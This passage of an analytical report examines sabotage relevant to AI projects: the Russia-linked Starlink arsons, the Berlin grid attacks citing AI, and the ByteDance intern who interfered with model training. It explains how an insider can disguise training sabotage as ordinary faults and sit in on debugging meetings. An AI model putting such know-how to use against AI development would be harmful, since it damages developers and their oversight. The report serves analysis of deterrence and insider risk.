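German police arrested two Turkish citizens on 12 October, 19 days after the fire. Tomasz Siemoniak, the Polish minister who oversees the intelligence services, said his government had "no doubt" that Russian intelligence was responsible, according to ABC News' *Poland blames Starlink sabotage on Russia* (2026). Tusk called the fire "another act of hybrid warfare".

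Six days after those arrests, somebody tried to burn Starlink equipment in Vilnius, Lithuania. Daily Baltic's *Arson attempt targets SpaceX premises housing Starlink equipment* (2026) reports that SpaceX was renting the premises, on the grounds of a commercial data centre. The authorities had warned the company a day or two earlier, and its employees put the fire out before the fire brigade arrived.

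Starlink's service continued without interruption, and the company suffered no major loss. Vilmantas Vitkauskas, who heads Lithuania's crisis management centre, said a successful fire would probably have caused some disruption, but other stations were available (Daily Baltic, *Police investigate attempted arson of Starlink equipment in Vilnius*, 2026). An AI developer with spare chips at another site would be in a similar position, though few could replace a whole campus as easily as Starlink could replace nine antennas.

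Eleven days after the attempt, Lithuanian police said they had identified two suspects. Daily Baltic's *Police identify two suspects in attempted Starlink arson in Vilnius* (2026) describes them as residents of Germany, one with Turkish and German citizenship and the other with Serbian and German citizenship. They had arrived in Lithuania the day before the fire and left afterwards. Both were already in custody in Germany when police named them as suspects.

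The police also linked the two men to an earlier attack on Starlink equipment in Bulgaria and to the suspects in the Polish case. If the police are right, a few people were responsible for attacks in three countries.

### Why a state hires criminals

Hiring an arsonist is less risky for a government than sending an intelligence officer, who would embarrass it directly if caught and may know about other operations. Some people who carried out attacks for Russia say they did not know Moscow had hired them. If that is true, they could not identify the sponsor even if they confessed fully.

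Proxies are also easy to replace. Siemoniak says Russia began recruiting "disposable agents" through the messaging service Telegram for attacks in Poland in early 2024, and now increasingly recruits people with ties to organised crime. A gang can supply several people at once, and someone to manage them. The sponsor does not have to train anyone and loses little when the police make an arrest.

Hired arsonists are cheaper but do worse work. The Vilnius attempt failed within minutes of someone noticing the fire, whereas Stuxnet ran for about three years before anyone discovered it. Police may also know the criminals well already, and a sponsor who reuses them lets investigators link the attacks. Police found suspects for the two Starlink fires in less than three weeks, while the public learned the name of Stuxnet's insider about 17 years after the sabotage.

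The sponsor may not mind much if the arsonists are caught quickly. Western officials believe that such attacks are meant partly to use up investigators' time, as well as to spread fear and weaken support for Ukraine. If so, even a failed arson can partly succeed. The Starlink cases kept police and prosecutors busy in Poland, Germany and Lithuania, while the sponsor risked only a handful of hired men. These cases are the best evidence so far that sabotage can require little from the attacker, although they mostly caused a nuisance.

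A state probably could not stop an AI project by hiring arsonists. They might burn equipment outside a data centre, but secretly corrupting a training run takes expertise and access that they are unlikely to have. A state that wanted to delay a project by months would also have to trust people who had failed at simpler jobs.

### From the arsonists to Russia

The case against Russia over the Polish fire has several links, and the evidence becomes thinner the closer it gets to Moscow.

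In early November, German police arrested a third Turkish citizen, whom they suspect of directing the two men from Germany. They seized eight mobile phones and some ammunition, according to The Insider's *German police arrest Turkish man suspected of organizing arson attack* (2026). Der Spiegel had earlier reported, citing unnamed sources in several countries, that investigators suspected a Turkish gang called the Daltons of carrying out the arson for Moscow.

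Russia detained the gang's suspected leader in 2024, and Turkey asked for his extradition. German intelligence officials say Russia released him instead and took him under its protection. That would have given Russian intelligence a contact in the gang and leverage over its leader. His release would not prove that anyone used this connection to order this fire, since Russia might have had other reasons to shelter him.

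Turkish police raided addresses in 30 provinces on 27 October and detained 85 people, 35 of them minors, on suspicion of belonging to the Daltons gang. Jones (2026), in *Turkey detains 85 after raids on gang suspected over Starlink fire*, says only that the gang is suspected of involvement in the fire. Turkey has its own reasons to pursue organised crime, so the raids add nothing to the evidence that the gang worked for Russia.

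| Claim about the Polish fire | Support by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Two Turkish men set it | A German court found Poland's extradition request convincing |
| A third man directed them from Germany | Police suspicion, and a separate German investigation |
| The Daltons supplied or hired them | Der Spiegel's unnamed sources |
| Russian intelligence ordered it | "No doubt", according to the Polish government; German prosecutors call it a suspicion |

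Each link in a chain like this adds uncertainty. If prosecutors were 90 per cent sure of each of three links, given the ones before it, they would be only 73 per cent sure of the whole chain. A government can be more confident if it has separate evidence about the sponsor, such as an intercepted message. Siemoniak may have had such evidence when he spoke of "no doubt", but outsiders cannot check.

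No court has yet tested the claim against Russia. The Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart decided on 19 November that Germany could extradite the first two men, and found that the acts Poland suspected them of were also punishable under German law, according to Зеркало.az's *Суд в ФРГ разрешил выдать Польше двух турок по делу о поджоге* (2026). The decision, which is not a finding of guilt, also set conditions for the men's treatment in Polish custody.

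Germany then handed the two men to Poland, prosecutors announced on 3 December. PCh24.pl's *Turcy podpalili stację Starlink?* (2026) reports that the prosecutors suspected the men of acting for Russian intelligence. According to Haberler's *Starlink kundaklaması şüphelisi iki Türk Polonya'ya iade edildi* (2026), Polish investigators expected to question them the following week on suspicion of sabotage, terrorism and working for a foreign intelligence service.

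Lithuanian politicians were also more definite than the police. On the day of the fire, before the police had named any suspect, Prime Minister Mindaugas Sinkevičius said Russia was "most likely" behind it, according to The Brussels Times' *Lithuania accuses Moscow of sabotage attacks* (2026). Eleven days later, the authorities had identified suspects but spoke only of possible links to Russia. Sinkevičius was probably reasoning from the target, the timing and the similar fires elsewhere, which are reasonable grounds for suspicion but weak evidence for a conviction.

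A Polish conviction for working for Russian intelligence would be much stronger public evidence than any of these statements. It still might not make Russia legally responsible for the fire, because the Dutch government's test of effective control requires more than payment. If Russian officers asked a gang leader for a fire and left him to arrange the rest, lawyers could argue for years about whether Russia had effective control. That question doesn't arise for a hacking operation once someone has proved that the FSB or GRU carried it out.

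### Whether the attacks fell

The arrests, extraditions and Turkish raids punished suspected proxies but not the presumed sponsor. They did not immediately end the attacks on Starlink, since the Vilnius attempt came six days after the arrests over the Polish fire. The men who made that attempt may already have had their instructions, or the organiser, who was still free, may have sent them despite the arrests.

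Lithuania's government also called a meeting of its National Security Commission and urged businesses to follow official security advice. The warning to the company in Vilnius may well have done more good than the arrests in Germany, because a security worker's quick reaction saved the equipment. Giving such a warning only requires guessing the next target correctly, which the fires in Poland and Bulgaria had made fairly easy.

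There is little sign that public accusations have discouraged Russia. By October 2026, the Associated Press had counted more than 210 incidents across Europe since February 2022 that Western officials regard as sabotage or other hostile activity linked to Russia, an average of one every eight days. This total does not show whether the rate is rising or falling. It also depends on which incidents officials blame on Russia, so better investigation could raise it even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

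Officials see no improvement. Siemoniak told a conference in October that no week passed without such activity in Poland. He said that a conviction closes the case in organised crime, whereas Russia's services keep changing their methods and have unlimited resources. Beate Gangås, the head of Norway's Police Security Service, told the same conference that this was "the most serious situation since the Second World War". Both run organisations that compete for public money, which is a reason for some caution about their language, but neither claimed that attribution had stopped the attackers.

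## The Berlin blackouts and other unsolved attacks on electricity supply

Police found suspects for the Starlink fires in less than three weeks. After each of two arson attacks on Berlin's electricity supply, German investigators took about six months to find suspects, even though people claiming responsibility had explained their reasons online. The authorities suspect left-wing extremists of both attacks and of an earlier one that stopped Tesla's factory outside the city. The name that comes up most often is Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group), which people have used since 2011 to claim responsibility for sabotage in and around Berlin. They object to AI, among other things, so an AI project might have enemies like them as well as rival states.

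### Three attacks and their costs

In March 2024 arsonists cut power to Tesla's car factory in Grünheide. According to DW's *Berlin blackout* (2026), this was the most serious of several attacks on the company in Germany. It halted production for days, and nearby towns lost power too. Tesla estimated that it lost hundreds of millions of euros.

An AI developer would probably lose less from an outage of the same length. At the rate used above for the Gladstone claim, leaving a $2 billion data centre idle for a week wastes about $7.7 million. Backup generators might also keep parts of the site working.

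An attack in September 2025 hit Adlershof, a district of Berlin with a large technology park. About 50,000 households and businesses lost power, some for more than two days. *Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (Mandurino, 2026) puts the damage at up to €70 million, or an average of up to €1,400 per customer.

The third attack, on 3 January 2026, caused Berlin's longest blackout since the Second World War. It cut off about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses in the south-west of the city in freezing weather. *Consequences of the Berlin blackout*, an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW, reports that the blackout affected about 100,000 people and that 74 care homes lost power. Many people also lost their heating. The city opened swimming pools around the clock so that residents could shower, and used buses as warm shelters.

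| Date | Households without electricity |
|---|---:|
| Saturday 3 January | 45,000 |
| Sunday 4 January | about 35,000 |
| Monday 5 January | about 30,000 |
| Tuesday 6 January | about 24,700 |
| Wednesday 7 January | supply restored by a temporary repair |

If the operator reconnected people steadily between these dates, the average household went without electricity for roughly two and a half days. Nobody has published a total for the losses. An expert commission that reviewed the blackout left the figure out of its report, according to the Ukrainian news site Internetua (2026).

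A fourth attack, on 5 October 2026, did far less harm. According to *Linksextremistischer Brandanschlag auf die Stromversorgung in der Nacht zum 5. Oktober 2026*, the Berlin government's written answer to two members of the right-wing AfD party, Kohler and Vallendar (2026), the fire cut off 19 businesses for 106 minutes, until the grid operator started a mobile generator. Added together, the businesses' outages came to 1.4 days. The equivalent total in January was about 6,000 days.

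Neither group of attackers has revealed what it spent, but their costs probably differed by much less than that factor. Calculating the return on sabotage from the January blackout alone would overstate the typical return, because that attack was unusually successful. OSW also sees signs of professionalism in the January attack, which suggests that the attackers prepared for longer than the act itself would indicate.

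### AI as one grievance among many

On 4 January a letter claiming responsibility for the attack appeared on Indymedia, a left-wing website. The writers said their targets were the fossil fuel economy and "energy-guzzling" technologies. Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure* reports that they called AI's demand for energy "insatiable" and complained about smart cities, surveillance and people's dependence on phones. According to BeBeez's *Activists responsible for Berlin power cuts cite data centers in pamphlet* (2026), which reposts an article from the trade publication DatacenterDynamics, they also objected to data centres' use of drinking water.

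The authors urged others to sabotage data centres and the chip industry, but listed these alongside power grids, car makers, arms companies, air travel, villas, yachts, spaceships and golf courses. Neither article reports that they named an AI project they wanted to stop or made any demand of an AI company.

The attack's effects don't suggest a campaign against AI either. It left tens of thousands of homes without power, but BeBeez found no major reports of interruptions at data centres. One operator, NorthC, said the blackout had not affected it. The people who claimed the attack said they had deliberately chosen wealthier districts. They apologised to poorer residents but had little sympathy for the owners of the area's villas. In a further statement on 8 January, they expressed regret and said they would have acted in warmer weather if they had known the consequences.

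These circles were already hostile to technology companies. DW reports that in 2020 a group using the Volcano name claimed an arson attack on a Berlin telecommunications institute, which it accused of helping to develop a COVID-19 tracking app. According to German intelligence reports, the group attacked Tesla because it saw the company as a symbol of a "totalitarian system", and because of the company's technological expansion and effect on the environment. In *Lichterkette für den Standort*, published in the left-wing weekly Jungle World, Bierl (2024) found no sensible criticism of capitalism in the letter claiming the 2024 attack.

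The ideas have spread beyond one group. Jugl-Kuntzsch's *„Switch-Off – the system of destruction“* examines a campaign that began in early 2023 and invites anyone to join its fight against capitalism and environmental destruction. Germany's domestic intelligence service considers it the most important current left-wing extremist campaign. Such a campaign can give separate attackers shared reasons to act without directing them.

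The people who claimed the October 2026 attack, calling themselves "Kinder des Zorns" ("Children of Wrath"), had a narrower aim. *Stromnetzsabotage in Berlin* (Steinmüller, 2026) reports that they said they had targeted three technology companies because the companies' products have both civilian and military uses. They also wanted to damage Berlin's reputation as a place for technology and arms businesses. Their complaint was about weapons, but many AI companies with military customers would fit the same description.

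Stopping AI was therefore one aim among several in January and apparently not the main one in October. A letter is imperfect evidence of motive, because its writers want sympathy and may add popular causes after choosing a target. But if these writers meant what they wrote, an AI company could do little to satisfy them, because it would still own data centres and use a lot of electricity even if it abandoned its most advanced project. A state that used sabotage under MAIM, by contrast, would have a demand that its rival could meet.

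### What a claim of responsibility can prove

Within days of the January attack, people who said they belonged to the original Volcano Group of 2011 disowned it in another statement. They wrote that their own targets had been German military deployments and arms exports, never basic services or people's everyday lives. They also distanced themselves from other recent attacks under the name. Anyone can sign a letter with someone else's name, and Computer Weekly points out that nobody can verify who wrote any of these statements.

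Berlin's police and government judged the first letter credible, while OSW makes the stronger claim that the authorities confirmed it as authentic. If it is authentic, its writers would have taken part in the attack or been in contact with those who did, but investigators would still have to identify the writers.

The Volcano Group signature is less help in identifying attackers than it might seem. According to OSW, the group consists of scattered, leaderless cells that act independently. If that is right, the name is more a shared label than an organisation. One cell could truthfully disown another's attack, and catching the members of one might reveal little about the others. The people who claimed the Adlershof attack by letter called themselves only anarchists, yet OSW lists it among the attacks attributed to the Volcano Group.

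A state could also use such a label to hide its involvement. Some German media speculated that a foreign government had instigated the attacks, at a time when officials were already blaming Russia for sabotage in Germany. Russia denies responsibility for that sabotage. If a state hired local criminals, as Poland says Russia did for the Starlink fire, police would have much the same kind of suspect as in a home-grown attack.

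There is no public evidence of foreign involvement in the Berlin attack, and German security services consider it unlikely. The attack resembles others that extremists have claimed there for about 15 years. On 6 January, DW's *German prosecutors open terror probe into Berlin blackout* (2026) reported that the authorities were ruling out foreign involvement. That was three days after the fire, before anyone had publicly identified a suspect. "Unlikely" was the better-supported judgement, because investigators cannot know whether somebody paid the arsonists until they identify them.

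When somebody sabotaged electricity supplies in two German states around the beginning of September 2026, senior security officials in both at first said they could not rule out a foreign power. Within days the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, said the authorities believed a single climate extremist was responsible. ABC News' *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search* (2026) reports that police then arrested a 48-year-old man who had explosives with him. Police had also found letters at several sites that justified the attacks as part of the fight against fossil fuels.

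The letters seem to have pointed in the right direction, though no court has yet tested the case. The officials' first statements were also reasonable, because a month earlier the government had blamed Russia for an attempted drone attack on Leipzig/Halle Airport. But retaliating in those first few days might have meant punishing a state for what one man did.

### The investigations

On 6 January, federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation into that month's attack. The suspected offences are membership in a terrorist organisation, sabotage, arson and disruption of public services. Later in January, the authorities offered €1 million for information, an unusually large sum that Dobrindt defended as a sign of the seriousness of the situation. Ford and Burke (2026), in *Germany news*, reported no arrests at that point.

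The reward offer ran for four weeks and ended on 24 February. By then the federal police had received several hundred tips, according to *Halbes Jahr nach Stromausfall in Berlin* (Koch-Klaucke, 2026). In July a spokeswoman told Koch-Klaucke that officers were still checking them, but she would give no further details. A reward can only work if someone who knows the attackers is willing to talk, and few people know them when they work in small independent cells.

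Koch-Klaucke took the police's silence to mean that they had no promising lead. But four days later Mandurino, citing Welt am Sonntag, wrote in the same newspaper that the federal police had identified specific suspects for the January attack, although she gave no names or numbers. No arrest in the case is publicly known. If the report was accurate, the attackers were less protected than they appeared, and outsiders could not have known.

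In March 2026 police investigating the Adlershof case searched 17 homes and other premises in Berlin, Hamburg, Düsseldorf and the Brandenburg town of Kyritz. They seized mobile phones and equipment for detecting cameras and listening devices. Investigators suspect four people aged between 28 and 36 of sabotage against the constitutional order.

The four have gone to court over the seizures. n-tv's *Berliner Stromausfall-Verdächtige wehren sich gegen Razzia* (2026) reports that they want to stop the police from analysing the devices. If they win, the police will have to return the devices and may be unable to use them as evidence. *Ermittlungen treten auf der Stelle* (2026), in ZUERST!, a far-right magazine hostile to the suspects, says that all four deny the accusations. One suspect's lawyer said the evidence strongly suggested that the suspect had been far away at the time. The article also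 says the court could not decide on the complaints because it was still waiting for the files.

A year after the attack, the police and prosecutors were still investigating the same four people, according to *Anschlag auf Strom in Adlershof* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa-AFX.

Investigators know even less about the October 2026 attack. In its answer to Kohler and Vallendar, the Berlin government said neither the police nor the city's intelligence service had any information about "Kinder des Zorns" or any connection it might have with the Volcano Group. It wouldn't say whether it considered their letter genuine. Police nevertheless class the motive as left-wing. Prosecutors are investigating the attack as ordinary arson, without the terrorism charges of the January case.

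Berlin's intelligence service counts about 650 people in the city's violence-oriented far left. Police cannot search hundreds of homes just because the occupants share an ideology, and the attackers may not be among those counted. Attributing the attacks to left-wing extremists helps the authorities decide whom to watch, but it does not identify a person whom a court could convict.

The clearest punishment so far has fallen on Berlin's mayor, Kai Wegner. He played tennis on the day the January blackout began and made false claims about how he had coordinated the response. In July he gave up his candidacy for the September election. His withdrawal did not harm the attackers, and it shows that a badly managed recovery can add to the effects of an attack.

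### Operators' duties and public grid data

Germany was already preparing a law to protect critical infrastructure, the KRITIS-Dachgesetz, when the January attack took place. The bill under discussion that month would have required companies and some public institutions to assess their risks and prepare plans for sabotage, other attacks and natural disasters. It also set common rules for reporting major disruptions, gave federal authorities a stronger role and required each state to set up a central body to apply the rules. In late January, Dobrindt promised that parliament would adopt the law within days.

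The Local's *Berlin offers 1 million euro reward for information on blackout culprits* reports that some energy companies and business groups thought the bill too bureaucratic to be effective. But critics of Berlin's response to the blackout complained about slow decisions and a shortage of generators, and planning can reduce both problems. The quick recovery in October, when the operator needed one mobile generator for 19 businesses, is a small example of what preparation can do, though supplying 45,000 households in the same way would be much harder.

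The expert commission reached a similar view in July. It called the January attack terrorism and a warning to other cities, and concluded that Berlin was unprepared for anything larger or longer. It recommended more federal money for emergencies and a chief resilience officer for the city. Wegner replied that Berlin was already carrying out 66 protective measures.

The attack also started an argument about how much the public should know about the electricity grid. Franziska Giffey, the Berlin minister responsible for energy, said the attackers had probably used published information and that security must come before transparency. Dobrindt agreed that "we already disclose too much public information about our critical infrastructure". Some critics feared that the new law would force operators to reveal more.

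The attackers denied using public data for this purpose, writing in their letter that the equipment they damaged was "not publicly documented". Neither they nor Giffey offered proof, and the attackers had a reason to exaggerate their skill. If they were telling the truth, less transparency would not have prevented the blackout.

Secrecy about the grid also has drawbacks. Builders need to know where they can safely dig, and local councils and companies need grid information to plan new connections, including those for data centres. Researchers and journalists use public records to check whether operators spend enough on reliability. Removing a document from a website does not delete the copies that others have already made, and it does not protect against people who learn about the grid through their work.

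A sensible compromise would be to share the most sensitive details only with people who can show they need them, while still publishing how often supply fails and how quickly operators restore it. These figures let the public judge whether protection is improving, and may help deter attackers if they show that attacks can achieve little.

### The Metcalf attack

A much older American case shows how long such investigations can stay open. In April 2013 somebody shot at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and caused more than $15 million in damage. The owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), rerouted power and avoided a large blackout, but repairs took nearly a month. The company offered a $250,000 reward, but more than 13 years later no court has convicted anyone.

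American officials disagreed about whether the attack was terrorism. Jon Wellinghoff, who headed the federal energy regulator when it happened, told The Wall Street Journal in 2014 that it was the most significant act of domestic terrorism ever to involve the US grid. The FBI said it had found no sign of terrorism. With no suspect and no letter claiming responsibility, neither could say much about the motive.

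PG&E announced plans to spend about $100 million over three years on protecting its substations, more than six times the damage from the attack. Regulators also introduced compulsory security standards for the most important sites across the country. Some of this protection was probably overdue, so not all of the expense should count as a loss from the attack. But comparing the attackers' costs with the repair bill alone would leave out most of what PG&E went on to spend.

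In October 2015, CNN reported that Caitlin Durkovich, an official at the Department of Homeland Security, had said there was some indication that an insider was responsible. An insider can still be hard to find, because many current and former employees and contractors may know a large site, and knowing it well is not evidence of attacking it. The suspicion may also be mistaken, since an outsider who studies a target carefully can appear to have worked there.

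## The ByteDance intern and the risk from insiders

Nobody has confirmed whether an insider took part in the Metcalf attack, but an insider did interfere with the training of AI models at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. The company dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, for this in August 2024, and he has since admitted it. The case is closer to the sabotage envisaged under MAIM than a burnt cable or a broken centrifuge, because the target was the training itself, although the company blamed a personal grievance, not a foreign state.

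### What ByteDance claimed and what it denied

The South China Morning Post reported that social media posts in October 2024 alleged a ByteDance intern had disrupted training on more than 8,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and caused tens of millions of dollars in losses. ByteDance confirmed that an intern had "maliciously interfered" with a research project in its commercial technology team, but called the rumours seriously exaggerated. In the same statement, which Futurism quotes in English, the company denied any effect on its commercial projects, its online business or its large AI models.

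A rough calculation supports the company on this point. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, $20 million pays for 8,000 chips for 52 days. Even the lowest reading of "tens of millions" would therefore mean that the intern had wasted nearly all the work those chips did for almost two months.

On 5 November ByteDance told its staff that the interference had taken place in June and July and that Tian had been unhappy with how his team allocated resources. It also informed his university and two industry associations that fight fraud. Company insiders quoted in iFeng's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) say that ByteDance at first left any further punishment to the university. They say it decided to sue because Tian repeatedly denied responsibility, blamed other interns and complained to the police that people were spreading lies about him.

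A Beijing court accepted the lawsuit later that month. TechNode (2024) reported that ByteDance wanted 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Insurance Journal (2024) noted that Chinese companies often sue employees but rarely sue interns or seek such large sums. At $2 per chip per hour, $1.1 million would pay for 1,000 chips for 23 days. That is a plausible loss for a research project and far below the rumoured figure.

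In early December, while ByteDance was suing Tian, a study of image generation with him as lead author won a best paper award at NeurIPS, one of the leading AI research conferences. Tian's old department at ByteDance had produced the paper jointly with Peking University, according to TechNode.

### Ten days or four months

In a podcast in October 2026, Tian said that a new intern had been taking computing resources from gentler colleagues and stopping their work, and that the team had complained to its leader but nothing had changed. He then interfered with that intern's experiments. He called this "simple justice" but also immature and wrong, and denied that he had been short of chips himself. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), an article sceptical of his account, reports that Tian himself said the other intern differed from him in having administrator rights and acting more openly.

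Former colleagues responded with a long document, which three of them signed. The Chinese news site Phoenix Tech (凤凰网科技) checked the signatories' backgrounds for *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) and found that all three had been interns at ByteDance and two were joint first authors on one of the affected projects. That put them in a position to know what happened, though their own work had also suffered.

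| Account | Duration | Work affected |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | June and July 2024 | One team's research project |
| Tian | About five occasions in about ten days | One intern's experiments |
| Former colleagues | Four months | A research project using up to 100 chips, then Goku, a large video-generation project |

The colleagues' account is hard to reconcile with either the company's or Tian's. They describe Goku as strategically important and say the trouble also took up the time of engineers outside the research group. ByteDance had a commercial reason to play down the damage in 2024, and then a legal reason to prove as much of it as possible. Neither the company nor Tian had responded to the document when Phoenix Tech published its article.

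The court found that Tian had broken his contract and awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan of the 8 million it had claimed, but rejected its demand for an apology. Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the ruling, reported that he also forfeits all his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his wages for three years plus some of the company's legal costs, so the forfeited wages may be part of the sum. He called the award fair. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026.

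His career has survived. Investors have since put nearly $30 million into his new AI company, at a valuation of $200 million. DoNews's *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”：以暴制暴* (2026) quotes him as saying that the attention was certainly good for a start-up. Few dismissed interns have a NeurIPS prize to show investors, so others could not count on the same outcome. But the most talented researchers could do the most harm from inside, and they are also the hardest to punish through the job market.

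### Why colleagues took it for bad luck

According to the document, Goku's training kept going wrong between May and July 2024. When only a few machines malfunction, the cause could be the hardware, the data, the settings or the software. The faults did not always recur, so the team could not be sure it had fixed anything even when training returned to normal. Ruling out each possible cause took a new round of experiments.

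The team was right to look for innocent causes first, since some ordinary faults at ByteDance had no obvious cause either. Suppose that one fault in 1,000 is deliberate, and that sabotage is 20 times as likely as an ordinary defect to produce a fault that keeps returning without explanation. The chance that such a fault was sabotage would then be only about 2 per cent, so accusing a colleague on that basis would almost always be wrong.

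An insider has further advantages over a hacker. Engineers change their software and data all the time, so one more change attracts no attention, and an insider knows which failures their colleagues would consider normal. An insider may also join the search for the fault. The former colleagues say that Tian attended the meetings in which the team tried to work out what was going wrong, where the saboteur would have heard the team's theories.

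Much of the loss was therefore the team's time. An engineer who spends a week looking for a defect that doesn't exist has lost that week even if no training run was ruined, and then has to wonder which earlier results to trust. Iranian engineers lost confidence in their equipment in the same way after Stuxnet. Such losses are difficult to value in court because nobody can say exactly which failures were deliberate.

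### How quickly the records produced a name

According to the document, the team had been unsure for months whether anyone was responsible. On 30 July 2024, a team member happened to find signs of deliberate interference on one machine. Login records showed that Tian was the only person besides the machine's usual user who had been on it. By the next day, the team had found more evidence in his files and concluded that he was responsible.

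States can rarely identify a saboteur as easily as an employer can. The specialists who investigated the attack on Poland's energy system could not agree on which Russian service was responsible. An employer owns the systems on which the sabotage took place, has given every user an account in their own name, and knows who had access. It can call the suspect into a meeting and withdraw their access at once, as ByteDance did.

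Internal records do not always identify the culprit. Somebody may use a colleague's account, and an insider with enough authority might alter the records or prevent them from being kept. The records may also show an innocent person on the machine who had a good reason to be there. In this case Tian's admission has removed any doubt about who did it, which is unusual. Accounts of how long the sabotage lasted range from ten days to four months, so the records have not settled that question.

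A state that uses an insider against an AI project should therefore expect to lose the insider once the victim realises it has been attacked. The state can hope to stay hidden itself, as the sponsor of a hired arsonist can, but a trusted engineer inside a leading AI company may take years to recruit or place and would be much harder to replace than an arsonist.

### Grievance, belief, money and threats

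Insiders turn against their employers for different reasons, and a defence that works against one kind of insider may not work against another. Tian was an aggrieved insider, over resources according to ByteDance and over a colleague's behaviour according to him. Aggrieved insiders usually have a history of complaints, so a manager has some chance of noticing the risk before they act. They have no sponsor and may stop once someone deals with the complaint.

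Ideological insiders object to the project itself, so better pay or a kinder manager would not satisfy them. A data-centre worker might share the views of the people who claimed responsibility for the January blackout in Berlin and urged others to sabotage data centres. An engineer might come to believe that the company is about to build an AI nobody can control. An employer could persuade some engineers with this worry by taking it seriously, since many would rather have the project made safe than wrecked.

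A paid insider acts for money, a better job or a share in a rival business. Such a person is the obvious recruit for a foreign intelligence service, but may not know who is really paying. The motive can be hard to establish even decades later. The Dutch engineer who brought Stuxnet into Natanz was helping an intelligence service, but we cannot infer from that whether he did it for money or out of conviction.

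Coerced insiders act because somebody threatens them or their family. They may have an excellent record and no wish to harm anyone. The most visible warning sign is having relatives in a country whose government might threaten them, but thousands of loyal employees have such relatives too. Coerced insiders are the most likely to welcome a way out, if they trust their employer to protect them.

These motives overlap, and some harmful insiders have none of them. 华龙网's *员工为干私活腾空间用代码17小时删光公司89TB数据，被判赔20.4万元* (August 2026) reported that a Chinese employee had deleted 89 terabytes of company data to make room for private work, and had to pay 204,000 yuan. The employee apparently wanted storage space and didn't care about the company's loss, so this was not sabotage in the sense used here, though the result for the company was much the same.

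### Linwei Ding and the difference between theft and sabotage

The best-documented recent case of an insider at a leading AI company concerns theft. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he began taking confidential files in 2022, while an early-stage Chinese company was trying to recruit him. He then founded a company in China that proposed to train large AI models. The files described the chips, networks and software Google uses to train its models, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

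A thief takes something and usually wants to use it, and both the taking and the use leave evidence. At Ding's trial, prosecutors laid a timeline of his copying beside one of his business activities. They argued that he copied more documents when potential investors asked for more technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. A saboteur takes nothing and doesn't have to profit visibly. But sabotage that has any effect gives the victim something to investigate, while stolen files can go unmissed for years because the project carries on as before.

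A state that has recruited an insider has a reason to prefer theft to sabotage. It can keep learning from the insider until someone notices, whereas sabotage may end the arrangement and delay the rival by only a few weeks. The insider might also be the state's best source on how close the rival is to a red line. The state would probably risk losing the insider only if it thought the rival was about to win.

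In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The US Department of Justice said in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that he had acted to benefit China. Seven months later the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

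Ding had applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government, and prosecutors had documents about building a computing platform for China's needs. Judge Chhabria did not think this was enough to prove economic espionage. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes a passage in which he found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. The evidence suggested only that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

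American prosecutors had a known suspect, his files and his employer's cooperation, but could not prove a link to a state beyond reasonable doubt, perhaps because there was none. A competent intelligence service would leave even less evidence of its role than an engineer who applies openly for Chinese support, so a victim should not expect to find the sponsor by identifying the insider.

The case also shows how much the penalty can depend on that link. Each espionage count carried up to 15 years in prison. On 1 September Ding received a year less a day for the thefts and was ordered to pay Google's losses of nearly $190,000, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He is appealing. In October the State Department nevertheless sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned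 over US AI trade-secret theft*. A government can impose sanctions without meeting a criminal court's standard of proof.

### What protection costs

Companies can vet their staff, monitor what they do, give them a way to raise concerns, and require more than one person to approve important changes. These measures all cost money, and some can increase the risk from insiders.

American law doesn't require AI data centres to check the backgrounds of staff before giving them access, according to *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, though federal systems on commercial clouds have to meet separate security rules. A check when they were hired would probably have missed both Tian and Ding, since each had worked at their company for about three years before doing anything wrong. Repeating the checks would help detect debts or new foreign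 ties, but would be less useful for detecting a quarrel between interns.

Harmful insiders are also rare, so even an accurate check mostly flags innocent people. If five of a company's 10,000 employees would sabotage its work, a check that catches 80 per cent of saboteurs and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else would flag four saboteurs and about 200 loyal employees. If the company dismissed them all, it would lose about 50 loyal employees for each saboteur it removed.

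Foreign-born staff would probably bear much of that suspicion. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, and closed it after complaints that it encouraged suspicion of scientists with ties to China. AI companies recruit worldwide, and a researcher who feels distrusted can take a job with a competitor, possibly in the country the employer was worried about. Nationality is also a poor guide to who might be a threat. ByteDance could not have used it to single out a Peking University student in its Beijing operations.

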